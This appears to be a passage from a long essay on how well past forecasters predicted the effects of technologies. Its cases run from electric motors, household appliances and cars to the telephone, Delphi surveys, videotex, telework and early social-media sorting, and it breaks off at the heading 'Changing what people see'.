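But changes in the labour market also contributed to the American productivity gain. More than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States before 1914, and the war and then new laws ended this. Hourly industrial wages in the 1920s were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers chose workers more carefully and tried to keep them. David and Wright argue that the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. In Britain, where the schools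 and the labour market were different, manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. In 1900, even someone who understood the electric motor perfectly could not have forecast the size of the American gain without also predicting a world war and the immigration laws that followed it.

### Using the dynamo to predict the computer

David wrote his essay to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes as a historical analogy. Firms had to rebuild factories and change how people worked before electric motors raised productivity, and he thought they would have to make similar changes to benefit from computers.

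For a while he seemed to have been right. Gordon and Sayed (2024) estimate that output per hour in American private business grew 3.3% a year between 1996 and 2004, well above the 2.4% average for 1950–2009. Economists disagreed about how much of this growth came from an ordinary boom, but many attributed a large share of it to computers and the internet.

Productivity growth then slowed again, from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–2015, according to Murray (2018) in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* Gordon and Sayed give 1.1% for 2010–2019, the lowest of any decade on record. At 3.3% a year, output per hour rises by 38% in ten years, compared with 12% at 1.1%.

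The analogy correctly implied that weak productivity figures in 1990 did not prove that computers were useless, but it was a poor guide to when productivity would surge. David and Wright estimated that the American economy of the late 1980s had computerised about as far as factories had electrified by 1900. Factory productivity surged about twenty years after that, for ten years. On the same timetable, the computer surge should have run from roughly 2007 to 2017, when growth was in fact unusually slow. The actual surge came about a decade earlier and had ended by 2007.

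David and Wright had warned against using the analogy in this way. They said it was fair to argue from history that disappointment was premature, but not that a surge must come, or when. The figures also differ in scope, since those for the 1920s cover manufacturing and those for computers cover private business as a whole.

They saw some hope for a sustained surge in productivity, most of all from specialised handheld devices linked by networks, computerised ordering and invoicing between firms, and working from home, which would save on offices and transport. Handheld devices and online ordering spread widely over the next fifteen years, but productivity growth fell. The gains may still come, but David set no deadline for them, so his argument that they would come late cannot be shown to be wrong.

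### Housework

Pinchot promised housewives the comforts of electric cooking and other appliances, and promised workers more leisure. Thomas Edison had gone further in *Good Housekeeping* in 1912, predicting that the home would need less of a woman's attention and that she would become more of a domestic engineer than a domestic labourer.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan examined how household appliances changed housework in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*. Appliances made individual jobs much easier, but full-time housewives did not spend less time on housework overall. A 1974 study by Joann Vanek had found that they spent about 52 hours a week on it in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

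Cowan gives several reasons. Washing machines made each load easier, but families began to change their clothes and sheets more often. Households that had employed servants or sent their washing to a commercial laundry now did the work themselves. Many of the chores that disappeared, such as chopping wood and carrying coal, had belonged to men and children, so their disappearance saved the housewife little work. The car also added to her work, because shops that used to deliver stopped doing so and she had to drive to them.

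According to Cowan, the machines let a housewife in 1950 provide by herself a standard of health and cleanliness that would have taken a staff of three or four a century earlier. The forecasters were right about the effort each task would need but wrong about the total hours, because the amount of work grew. People wrongly expected the railway to do away with horses for much the same reason.

Later estimates are closer to what Edison predicted. The economist Valerie Ramey calculated in 2009 that women of working age spent about six fewer hours a week on work in the home in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by 2005. This is compatible with Vanek's result, because Vanek looked only at full-time housewives and Ramey included the growing number of women with jobs. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to appliances, since a woman who takes a job has less time for housework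 whatever machines she owns. Ramey also found that men's weekly hours rose by thirteen over the century, so the average for the whole population went up slightly.

### How Wells got from travel time to suburbs

Wells's *Anticipations* contains probably the best early forecast of how faster transport would change cities. He assumed that the spread of a population depends on how far people can conveniently travel. His figures imply that a worker will accept a journey of about an hour each way, so a city can extend four miles from its centre if people walk at four miles an hour, and thirty miles if they travel at thirty.

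The area within a commuter's reach grows with the square of the distance, so a radius of thirty miles covers over 2,800 square miles, about 56 times as much as a radius of four. Wells thought thirty miles an hour a very moderate estimate, and he expected that better-off commuters would eventually have a radius of over a hundred miles. He suggested that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to live almost anywhere in England south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

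He thought families with children would want to move out for gardens and country air, while other people would prefer to stay near the shops and theatres. The telephone and parcel deliveries would make distance less of a nuisance. City centres would survive mainly as places to shop and meet, and the line between town and country would blur until the word "city" sounded as old-fashioned as "mail coach".

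Wells also expected special roads for motor traffic, with the two directions kept apart. The Wilson Quarterly credits him with foreseeing limited-access freeways, a shift to private road vehicles that would leave only heavy freight to the railways, and the almost continuous urban belt between Boston and Washington.

His weakest assumption was that people would commute for an hour each way. Surveys from many countries since the 1970s have found that people average roughly an hour of travel a day in total, which leaves about half an hour for each leg of a commute. Halving the travel time halves the radius within which people can commute and cuts the area to a quarter. This, along with slower traffic than he hoped for, helps explain why few people commute to London from Exeter.

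Wells and Pinchot used similar reasoning. Each identified a technical limit that had kept people close together, and predicted that they would spread out once it was gone. Wells's forecast was more accurate partly because a household can move by itself, and many already wanted to, whereas a factory owner who moved to a village would have left suppliers and workers behind. Wells also considered why people might stay, and he could extend an existing trend, since trains and trams were already carrying commuters to new suburbs when he wrote.

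### Clean streets and horse manure

Early supporters of the car expected it to make cities more pleasant. In 1899 *Scientific American* predicted "clean, dustless and odorless" streets, where light vehicles on rubber tyres would move quickly and almost silently, and said this would relieve much of the strain of city life. Supporters also pointed out that a car took up about half as much road as a horse and carriage.

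Horse manure was a serious problem. In 1900 health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated that the city's 15,000 horses produced enough in a year to cover an acre to a depth of 175 feet. The forecast that cars would remove the manure was correct.

Nobody has produced the 1894 article in which *The Times* of London supposedly predicted that manure would bury the city's streets nine feet deep within fifty years. Rose Wild, a columnist at *The Times*, reported in 2018 that the paper's archive did not contain it. Writers often tell the story to show that technology, in this case the car, solves problems that look hopeless to people who extend trends, but it should not count as a failed forecast. The phrase "great horse-manure crisis of 1894" seems to come from the title of a 2004 essay by the historian Stephen Davies. The Rochester calculation is genuine, but it described one year's manure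 in an imaginary heap and was not a forecast.

### Who saw the harms coming

Another saying, often credited to the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl, is that it was easy to predict the car but hard to predict the traffic jam. Isaac Asimov made the same point in a 1953 essay, using 1880 as the year of the prediction.

This is doubtful as history, because traffic jams are older than cars. William Phelps Eno, an early campaigner for traffic rules, published an article in 1900 calling for urgent reform of New York's streets, where almost all the traffic was horse-drawn. Anyone in 1900 could have guessed that cars would sometimes get stuck too, but it was harder to foresee how many cars there would be. Cars that took up half the space of horse-drawn vehicles would relieve the streets only until there were twice as many vehicles, and the United States went from about 8,000 cars in 1900 to about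 23 million by the end of the 1920s.

People worried about road deaths before there were any cars. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited its speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. The drafters had heavy steam engines in mind, and the law was a precaution that included no estimate of deaths. By 1930, traffic accidents were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. A forecaster in 1900 would have needed to predict mass car ownership to come close to that figure.

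The most precise warning concerned lead. In 1925, soon after oil companies began adding it to petrol to stop engines knocking, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust would spread lead dust along busy streets. He thought the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. That is close to what happened, and American regulators did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s. By contrast, nobody in 1900 knew enough chemistry to forecast Los Angeles smog. Residents were complaining about it in the 1940s, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not show until around 1950 that sunlight produced it from the fumes of cars and refineries.

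In 1919 David White, the chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, rightly expected trouble with the American oil supply but was wrong about its date and cause. He wrote that production might pass its peak within about three years. It kept rising, with interruptions, until 1970. The country still became a net importer in the late 1940s, because demand had outgrown the rising supply.

Apart from the red-flag law, these warnings came when cars were already common, and the best of them came from a specialist who could explain specifically how exhaust caused the harm. Such warnings help a government that is prepared to act while a technology is spreading, but they do little for one that wants to know the consequences at the start. Nobody seems to have counted how many other warnings about the car proved unfounded.

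### Why new roads fill up

Road builders made the same kind of mistake as the people who expected appliances to shorten the housewife's week. They measured the traffic on a crowded road, built enough extra space for it, and expected the crowding to end. But the number of trips depends on how long they take. When a new road makes a journey faster, drivers switch to it from other routes, people who used to travel early or late to avoid the rush go back to the busiest hour, and some train passengers start to drive. Others make trips they would not have made before. Over the following years, families and firms move to places the road has made easier to reach. These changes add cars until the road is slow enough to put off more drivers.

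Planners could see this happening between the wars. Sir Charles Bressey's 1938 survey of London's roads described the Great West Road, built to relieve the old high street through Brentford. As soon as the new road opened, it carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route had carried, but traffic on the old route did not fall, and traffic on both kept growing. In 1962 the American economist Anthony Downs stated the pattern as a "law" that rush-hour traffic on urban expressways grows to fill the space available.

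The best-known test came much later, in 2011, when the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner compared American metropolitan areas and found that driving increased almost exactly in proportion to the length of motorway lanes. Governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so the traffic could have caused the roads. To address this, Duranton and Turner used the parts of the network that followed from a 1947 highway plan, nineteenth-century railway lines and the routes of early explorers, none of which could have responded to recent traffic, and got a similar result.

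A road that fills up can still be worth building, since the extra drivers are presumably going somewhere they want to go. But a forecast that leaves them out will wrongly predict lasting relief from congestion. British officials were still making such forecasts in 1994, 56 years after Bressey's survey, when a committee of government advisers told them to count the traffic that new roads create.

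## Organised studies of future effects, from aviation to the internet

Pinchot, Wells and the factory engineers each reasoned differently, and none left a procedure that others could follow. From the 1930s onwards, social scientists and engineers developed several such procedures. The simplest was to work through a list of topics and ask how an invention would affect each one.

### Aviation and the birth rate

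The sociologist William Fielding Ogburn used this approach for radio and then for aviation. He listed an invention's uses and worked out what further changes each would cause. According to the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought these "derivative" effects spread widely but grew weaker at each step. He liked to speculate about how the tin can might have helped lower the birth rate. One possible route is that canned food saves cooking time, which makes it easier for a wife to take a job, and women with jobs tend to have fewer children.

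In 1946 Ogburn and two colleagues published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which looked ahead to the end of the century. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes another sociologist, Daniel Bell, who counted 21 areas of life in the book, including religion, crime and farming. Ogburn took population first because it affects almost everything else, and concluded that aviation would probably reduce births slightly. Some couples had put off having a child to afford a car, and he expected some to do the same for an aircraft. Bell wrote that "one rubs one's eyes" at this.

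American births rose sharply in the year the book came out and stayed high into the 1960s. This does not refute Ogburn's forecast, because he claimed only that there would be slightly fewer births than without aircraft, and the baby boom would have hidden such a small effect. His mistake was to assume that large numbers of families would buy aircraft. People could park a car at home and drive it to work in most weather, but an aircraft needed a trained pilot and an airfield at each end. Most people bought tickets instead, and few couples would delay having a child because of the price of a ticket.

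Ogburn was nevertheless more cautious than many people in the industry. *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* praises him for relying on what ordinary people thought and felt while promoters were making wild claims. He was also cautious about a machine that would receive a newspaper by radio and print it at home. In a 1947 article quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he pointed out that people already had a cheap substitute, the ordinary newspaper that came by post or messenger. If he had asked what substitutes people had for private aircraft, he would have arrived at the train and the airline.

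Later researchers tried to make forecasters rely less on the first analogy that came to mind. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong in which at least five experts list as many similar cases as they can and rate how similar each one is. An administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the case rated most similar. An expert asked about private aircraft might have listed the yacht, which is expensive to keep, needs a harbour and never became a normal household purchase.

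### Looking back at the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead started with the telephone, whose effects were already familiar, and searched for people who had foreseen them. He and his colleagues collected forecasts made between 1876 and the Second World War, and he published the results in 1983 as *Forecasting the Telephone*.

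Pool called the book a retrospective technology assessment. An ordinary technology assessment is an organised study, usually for a government, of a technology's likely effects on society. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to carry out such studies. For example, OTA (1982) reported on how far information technology could meet American needs in education and training, at the request of a House committee and two subcommittees. Such reports mostly helped legislators choose between policies and made few dated forecasts that anyone could score.

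Elon University's summary of Pool's book lists predictions that the telephone would let families leave the cities, take business from the post office, create jobs, reduce loneliness, and help both the police and criminals. John Carty, who became chief engineer of AT&T, thought a world telephone system would require a common language and join all peoples "into one brotherhood". Journalists and reformers were the main source of the idea that the telephone would defeat crime. Neither the people who built telephone systems nor specialists in policing predicted this.

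Pool found the best forecasts among the people building the telephone business. In an 1878 letter to investors, Alexander Graham Bell compared the telephone to the gas and water pipes that already ran under large cities. He described wires from homes, shops and factories meeting at a central office, which could connect any two of them. Inventors and managers had to consider both what was technically possible and who would pay for it, while most other writers considered only one or neither. They could also make their forecasts come true. Social scientists, who might have been expected to do well, wrote very little about the telephone's effects.

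Thinking about buyers helped American telephone companies predict the telephone network, but they didn't foresee that many buyers would most want to use it for chatting. The sociologist Claude Fischer showed in 1988 that the companies spent decades selling the telephone for business and household errands. Many managers regarded chatting as a misuse of the line, and the companies began to advertise social calls in earnest only in the 1920s.

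William Preece of the British Post Office also reasoned from what buyers already had. In Elon University's version of his 1878 statement, he said that America needed the telephone more than Britain did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and servants. Collections of bad predictions often quote him as saying instead that Britain did not need it. His argument about a cheap substitute was sensible, and Britain did adopt the telephone much more slowly than the United States. But the Post Office contributed to that slow adoption, because it ran the telegraph and had a reason to hold back a rival.

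Pool's most useful finding for forecasters is that the telephone often had opposite effects. Before the telephone, firms in the same trade crowded into one district so that their owners and messengers could walk between them. Once they could telephone, some firms moved out to cheaper land, which helped suburbs grow. Others stayed in the centre and moved into skyscrapers, which would have been hard to run without telephones. Carty argued in 1908 that if messengers had to carry every message in and out of a skyscraper, the lifts they needed would leave little room for offices.

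Pool gave other examples. The telephone saved doctors some visits but let patients summon them more easily. Its ring interrupted people at home, but it also let them do business without going out or receiving visitors. In each case the telephone made contact easier, and people used it for different purposes. To predict the net effect on cities, a forecaster would also have needed to know about land prices, lifts and railways. The forecast that people would leave the cities would also be hard to score, since the suburbs support it but Manhattan does not.

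### The Delphi survey

Researchers at RAND, an American institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, distrusted committees because experts in a meeting may give way to the loudest speaker or refuse to abandon an opinion they have publicly stated. They developed the Delphi survey, which questions experts in several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, names anonymity and feedback as the method's two essential features. An earlier RAND project had looked for the best way to combine the tips of horse-racing experts, whose forecasts could be checked within a day.

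Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), the first published Delphi study, looked up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of these were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average only 14 or 15 people replied.

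The science panel first suggested inventions that were both needed and feasible, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the suggestions to 49. In the second round each expert estimated the chance that each item would arrive in various periods, from which the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave it a 50% chance. Experts whose answers were far from the majority's then had to give reasons, and the organisers sent a summary of these to everybody. The answers for widely accepted drugs that alter personality changed as follows:

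| Round | Median year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| 3 | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| 4 | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The median moved forward by 67 years in a few months. The experts may have persuaded one another, but Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the question, and the same people did not answer every time. Gordon and Helmer conceded that they could only guess why the answers had converged. Some experts may have just moved towards the majority. The minority who expected a delay of fifty years or more had argued that research had barely begun and that the public would react badly.

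A RAND experiment gives some reason to take agreement within a panel seriously. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave two-round Delphi surveys to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates. The spread of a group's answers was a better guide to its accuracy on short-range predictions than on factual questions. But these predictions covered only a short period, and a panel looking fifty years ahead can easily agree on the wrong date.

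In a review of his own study that he called cursory, Gordon later listed 13 of the 1964 forecasts as on target and five as big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. Those 18 were a small share of the forecasts, since four of the panels alone had dated 136 developments. The 72% success rate they imply may therefore not be comparable with the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener's list.

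He describes some of his 13 successes in terms that are easier to meet than the original forecasts. He lists "psychotropic drugs", which doctors were already prescribing in 1964, but the forecast was for widespread, socially accepted use to change personality. Oral contraceptives were on sale in the United States by 1960, so the open question was how cheap and common they would become. Gordon and Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, both count automatic translation as a success. The panel expected it by about the mid-1970s, decades before most people could use a good translation program.

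The only statistical result comes from Olaf Helmer, the study's other author. Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, cites a 1970 article by Robert Ament and reports that about 60% of the events given a 60% probability had occurred. This is good calibration, meaning that the stated probability matched how often the events happened. But the article appeared only six years after the study, so it could test only the earliest forecasts. Good calibration can also tell a planner little about which events will happen. A forecaster who gives 60% to every event, and sees 60% of them occur, has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. Helmer replied that a planner who knows how uncertain the future is will at least prepare for more than one outcome.

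The automation panel came closest to forecasting indirect effects, but its forecasts were poor. Almost all its members thought automation would cause a very serious unemployment problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The median forecast was that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce at some point between 1974 and 1979. Total US employment instead grew by about 40% between 1964 and 1979, as did the number of clerical workers, though not necessarily at the same rate. The panel also thought it fairly likely that governments or employers would shorten the working week by 20%, but full-time workers still commonly work about 40 hours.

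The population panel expected growth to slow and the world to have 5.1 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the early 1960s, would have given 6.4 billion, so extending a simple trend would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast, as Mullins would have predicted. Growth did slow, but later than the panel expected.

Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, focuses more on what the automation panel left out, including mobile phones, the internet and general-purpose computing. The science panel did forecast a central data store with wide access, which covers a small part of what the internet does. Evans also notes that the experts often put things in the wrong order, expecting household robots and automatic medical diagnosis decades before newspapers delivered to the home by facsimile. They thought each task needed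 its own machine, so they did not see that one cheap computer could do many of them. Another round of questionnaires would probably not have helped, because the experts were refining dates for a list that already had these omissions. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their method could not uncover the unexpected.

### Futures wheels and cross-impact tables

The futures wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented as a graduate student in 1971, is meant to fill such gaps. A group writes a change in the middle of a page, draws lines outward to its direct consequences, then adds the consequences of each of those, and so on in widening rings. If the change is "most families own a car", the first ring might include faster journeys, more road deaths and fewer horses. A line from "fewer horses" could lead to less demand for oats and hay, then to lower farm incomes. Around 1915 roughly a quarter of American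 cropland went to feeding horses and mules, so this was a large effect that someone thinking only about roads could easily overlook.

The futures wheel is quick and needs no special knowledge. It encourages people to follow several branches, while a cascade story follows only one. But it has no rule for removing weak ideas. If each item leads to five more, the third ring contains 125 consequences, and a reader cannot tell from the diagram which are likely. The diagram can also include two opposite effects, such as those of the telephone on cities, without anyone deciding which is stronger. Nobody seems to have collected old futures wheels and scored them, so the method's popularity in workshops is not evidence that it works.

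Helmer and his colleagues developed cross-impact analysis, which puts numbers on the links between events. Experts first estimate how likely each event is, and then how much each event, if it happened, would change the probability of the others. Suppose a panel gives home computer terminals a 40% chance of becoming common and demand for city offices a 20% chance of falling. If the panel thinks common terminals would raise the chance of a fall to 35%, the chance without them must be 10%, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. If the panel had separately put that chance at 15%, its estimates would contradict one another.

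Checking for such contradictions is useful but takes a lot of work. Applied to the science panel's final list of 31 developments, the method would require 930 estimates, one for each ordered pair. Helmer admitted such estimates came mostly from intuition, and he called the table the next best thing to a theory. He recommended the method for planning, where many subjects affect one another, and cited a 1974 study of transport in California. He gave no evidence that the resulting forecasts were more accurate.

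### The electronic home of 1998

In 1970, Paul Baran, an engineer who had helped invent the way the internet carries data, surveyed the likely market for home computer networks. He considered 30 services and expected an industry that would start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year, according to *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975). CircleID's *IFTF Tribute to Paul Baran* (2011) lists shopping, news and banking among the services. Small commercial networks for home computer users opened in 1979, but American online shopping did not reach $20 billion a year until about 2000.

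Baran helped found the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, which published a much broader study, *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, in 1982. John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and their colleagues wrote it as a technology assessment for the National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages of text one way, usually to a television, while videotex also let the user reply. *Technology Could Transform* (Reinhold, 1982) reported their estimate that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Tydeman and his colleagues also described life in a wired home in 1998. Pew Research Center later compared parts of this description with what happened, and the table adds some figures to that comparison.

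| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 40% of households have two-way videotex by 2000 | Videotex failed, but about 42% of households had internet access in 2000 |
| Much more information work takes place at home | About 3% of workers usually worked at home in 2000 |
| People receive news only on subjects they choose | This became common, mostly after 2000 |
| Home banking makes branches much less important | Online banking spread, but the number of bank branches grew until about 2009 |
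| Voters regularly decide routine questions by terminal | This did not happen |
| The two-party system might end | It did not |
| Home computers reorder groceries automatically | This is still uncommon |

The study also warned that terminals would send information about a household's habits out of the home, which is now one of the main complaints about the internet. Tydeman and his colleagues chose the wrong technology but got this right, because any two-way service has to receive information from its users. Forecasts that depended mainly on such basic features held up better after videotex failed than forecasts about politics, which also depended on what parties and legislatures would do. Giving voters a way to message one another did not change electoral rules that favour two large parties.

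They were also right to expect money from advertisers, who later paid for much of the web. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reports that they thought the speed of adoption would depend most on advertisers, whose money would reduce the cost to users. A new service would have to compete with the news and entertainment that households already got cheaply because advertisers paid for much of it. The American newspaper company Knight-Ridder opened a videotex service in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986 after heavy losses. In France, where the state telephone company gave terminals away, millions of homes used videotex. Pew Research Center blames the American failure on slow speeds and a lack of common standards, but the French case suggests that price mattered too.

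One of the study's forecasts came true, but for different reasons. The study suggested that more families might live with elderly relatives, because they could earn money working at a terminal. The share of Americans in households with several adult generations rose from 7% in 1971 to 18% in 2021, but housing costs, the need for care and immigration explain much more of this rise than electronic work does. Scoring the forecast only on its outcome would give the study credit for identifying a cause that played almost no part.

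Reinhold, Walton and Pew Research Center mention no portable terminal in their accounts of the study. The study was about the home and forecast effects only there, which made it hard to foresee the many uses that depend on carrying a connected computer, such as summoning a taxi or filming the police.

### Working from home instead of travelling

The most common forecast about these networks was that people would travel less. The engineer Jack Nilles coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973, and the oil crisis that began later that year made the idea attractive to governments. An article on computer conferencing in *Computers and the Future of Delphi* argued that people would increasingly question whether they had to meet in the same place at the same time. By 1982 the Institute for the Future expected men and women to do much of their work at a home terminal, with uncertain effects on travel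 and neighbourhoods.

The technology for working at home arrived well before the change in behaviour. The proportion of American workers who usually worked at home was 2.3% in 1980, 3.3% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2019. It jumped to about 18% in 2021 because of the pandemic, and then fell back only partly. Fast home connections had been common for more than a decade by 2021, but employers had worried about supervision, and many jobs still required people to be present. Someone who had forecast in 1980 that a fifth of the workforce would eventually work from home would have been roughly right after forty years, but could hardly have predicted that a pandemic would be the cause.

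Meanwhile, Americans' driving rose from about 1.5 trillion miles in 1980 to 2.7 trillion in 2000. Most of this growth had nothing to do with telework, but it shows that commuting alone does little to determine total travel. Telework can also lengthen the journeys that remain. A worker who lives 15 miles from the office and commutes five days a week travels 150 miles. If she cuts this to two days and moves to a house 40 miles away, she travels 160. She may also make separate trips from home that she used to combine with the commute. Odlyzko's point that communication and travel have tended to grow together applies here, although a worker who doesn't move house will usually travel less.

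### Collecting predictions about the internet

Elon University adapted Pool's approach to the internet, with support from the Pew Internet Project. Its researchers searched books, articles and speeches from 1990 to 1995 and put more than 4,000 predictions into a public database. Pool had worked a century after the telephone's invention, when many forecasts were hard to find. The Elon team collected predictions within about a decade of their being made, before anyone could know which would come true, so hindsight influenced their selection less.

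The database still over-represents people who wrote a lot and attracted attention. Caslon Analytics says it features "the usual suspects", such as Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll. Nobody seems to have scored all its predictions. Quartz compares 25 well-known predictions from the mid-1990s with what happened, which gives an idea of the range but not a success rate. Negroponte described a "Daily Me", a newspaper on subjects its reader had chosen, and some of his contemporaries feared that such services would divide the public. Stoll wrote in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that online shopping made little sense. He was right that much online information would be unreliable, but wrong to conclude that people would therefore not use it.

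Forecasters who correctly predicted the direction of a change could still misjudge its size. In 1999 Negroponte forecast a billion internet users by the end of 2000, but there were about 361 million.

In 2004 Pew and Elon began asking experts directly whether they agreed with statements about life in 2014. Nearly 1,300 people took part, some of whom had predictions in the database. About two-thirds expected at least one devastating attack on the country's information networks or power grid within ten years. There was no such attack on the American grid by 2014, and the first confirmed power cut caused by hackers, in Ukraine in December 2015, lasted only a few hours. More than half expected surveillance by governments and businesses to grow, which it did. In a 2008 round, about three-quarters correctly expected that by 2020 the mobile phone would be the main way most of the world's people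 reached the internet.

These percentages show how many experts agreed with a statement, not how likely they thought it was. If two-thirds agreed, they might have been certain or might have thought it only 55% likely, so a Brier score cannot be calculated from the surveys. The respondents were volunteers whom the organisers had invited or reached through other experts, and unlike participants in a Delphi survey, they had no second round in which to respond to one another's reasons. The written comments are often more informative than the totals because they show which assumptions the experts disagreed about.

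A list of statements also limits what survey respondents can predict. The organisers partly avoided this by inviting comments and, in later surveys, asking more open questions. In 2014 nearly 1,600 experts described life with connected devices in 2025. Many expected computing to be built into almost everything and to affect even ordinary tasks such as stocking the fridge. Wearable devices became common, but fridges that restock themselves did not. Tydeman and his colleagues had described automatic grocery orders for 1998, so by 2014 forecasters had been predicting for more than three decades that this convenience was about fifteen years away.

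Neither Pew nor Elon seems to have published a systematic score of the surveys, which is normal in the field. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), futurists give their reasons: they often offer several possible futures, clients may own the forecasts, and clients act soon after receiving one, so what happens later hardly matters to them. The last reason is unconvincing, since anyone hiring a futurist would want to know how earlier forecasts turned out. Pool was franker about the odds of being wrong. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) recalls his example of three possible outcomes with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%, where he would predict the third and also predict that he was probably wrong.

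### Replacement, prices and habits

Many of these studies, and forecasts made alongside them, make the same mistake as people who expected the railway to replace the horse. According to Caslon Analytics, the US General Accounting Office forecast in 1981 that electronic mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. The postal service employed more people in 2000 than in 1981, and mail volume had almost doubled since 1980. Computers had made it cheaper to print and address bills and advertisements, so companies posted more of them. Volume began to fall only after 2006, and by the early 2020s it was close to its 1980 level.

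The paperless office had a similar history. Quartz traces the idea to a 1975 magazine article, which expected paperless offices within about a decade. Office workers instead used more paper until the early 2000s, because they could print cheaply and e-mail brought them more documents to print. Paper use fell once people could read comfortably on portable screens. In both cases the forecasters correctly predicted a decline but expected it decades too early, and they missed the increase that came first, which mattered to post offices and paper mills.

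New technologies do sometimes replace old ones, so a rule that the old one always survives would be no better. In 1995 Bill Gates predicted that viewers would choose programmes whenever they wanted instead of following a broadcaster's schedule. He pointed out that they already recorded television and rented films, which showed that they wanted this control and would pay for it. Streaming later helped to put video rental shops out of business because it did the same job for the same customers without a trip to the shop. E-mail replaced the personal letter in much the same way, but it could not deliver a parcel, and for years it was a poor substitute for a printed bill.

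Existing habits, likely buyers and costs were therefore better guides than a machine's technical abilities, but only when the forecaster allowed for falling prices. In 1962 the physicist Dennis Gabor, who later took part in RAND's Delphi study, wrote that sending documents by telephone line would always be too expensive to be practical. According to Caslon Analytics, the consulting firm McKinsey forecast in 1981 that fewer than a million Americans would use mobile phones in 2001. The actual number was about 130 million. A million may have been a reasonable estimate of the number of buyers for a heavy, expensive car telephone. By 2001 an ordinary phone fitted in a pocket and was cheap enough for teenagers to have one, and people used it in ways that a survey of business customers in 1981 would not have revealed.

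## Social media: early predictions and the studies that tested them

Negroponte's "Daily Me" was an accurate prediction about a product, since people now get news that they or a company's software have chosen. The effects on those people are much harder to determine, because smartphones, partisan television and a financial crisis arrived at around the same time. But researchers can run experiments on social media, which nobody did with the car. They can pick users at random, change what those users see or pay them to stay away, and compare them with other users.

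### Sorting into like-minded groups

*Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson 1997, first presented in 1996) starts from the fact that a person can keep up with only so many others. In a small town, the baker talks to the butcher and the brewer because they live nearby. Online, he can spend the same hours talking to other bakers, which would teach him more about bread and less about other subjects.

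They turned this into a model with twelve people of three types. When people talked only to their neighbours, the average similarity between two people's knowledge was 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. When everyone could reach everyone else and chose to talk to their own type, it fell to 0.27. In that case, people of the same type knew the same things and people of different types had nothing in common. Since 18 of the 66 possible pairs were of the same type, the average was 18/66.

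Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson argued that online tools could narrow people's contacts, but would bring people together if they wanted variety. The prediction is therefore hard to refute, but it gives researchers something to measure, which is whether people's online contacts are narrower than the ones they would otherwise have.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, gave a longer and less guarded account. He argued that people who choose all their own news no longer come across views they did not ask for, share fewer experiences with strangers, and talk mostly to people who agree with them. Experiments in more than a dozen countries had found that discussion makes groups of like-minded people more extreme, partly because members hear mainly one side's arguments and partly because they want one another's approval. Sunstein thought serious problems would follow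 "by a kind of iron logic", although he accepted that the same process had probably helped the movement against slavery. The sociologist Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replied that the concern was exaggerated, because people also share experiences in everyday life and those were not disappearing.

Early evidence favoured Schudson. In 2011 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that the news sites American conservatives visited had audiences that were, on average, 7.5 percentage points more conservative than those of the sites liberals visited. The gap was 10.4 points for national newspapers and 39.4 points for the people with whom Americans discussed politics in person. The gap was smaller online because most people read a few large news sites.

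Facebook brought those friendships online. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that in 2020 the median American Facebook user got about half of what they saw from politically like-minded people and organisations, and about 15% from those with opposing politics. The prediction of sorting has therefore come partly true. Many feeds lean one way, but few people live in communities nearly as closed as those in the model, and some of the sorting predates the internet.

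### Changing what people see

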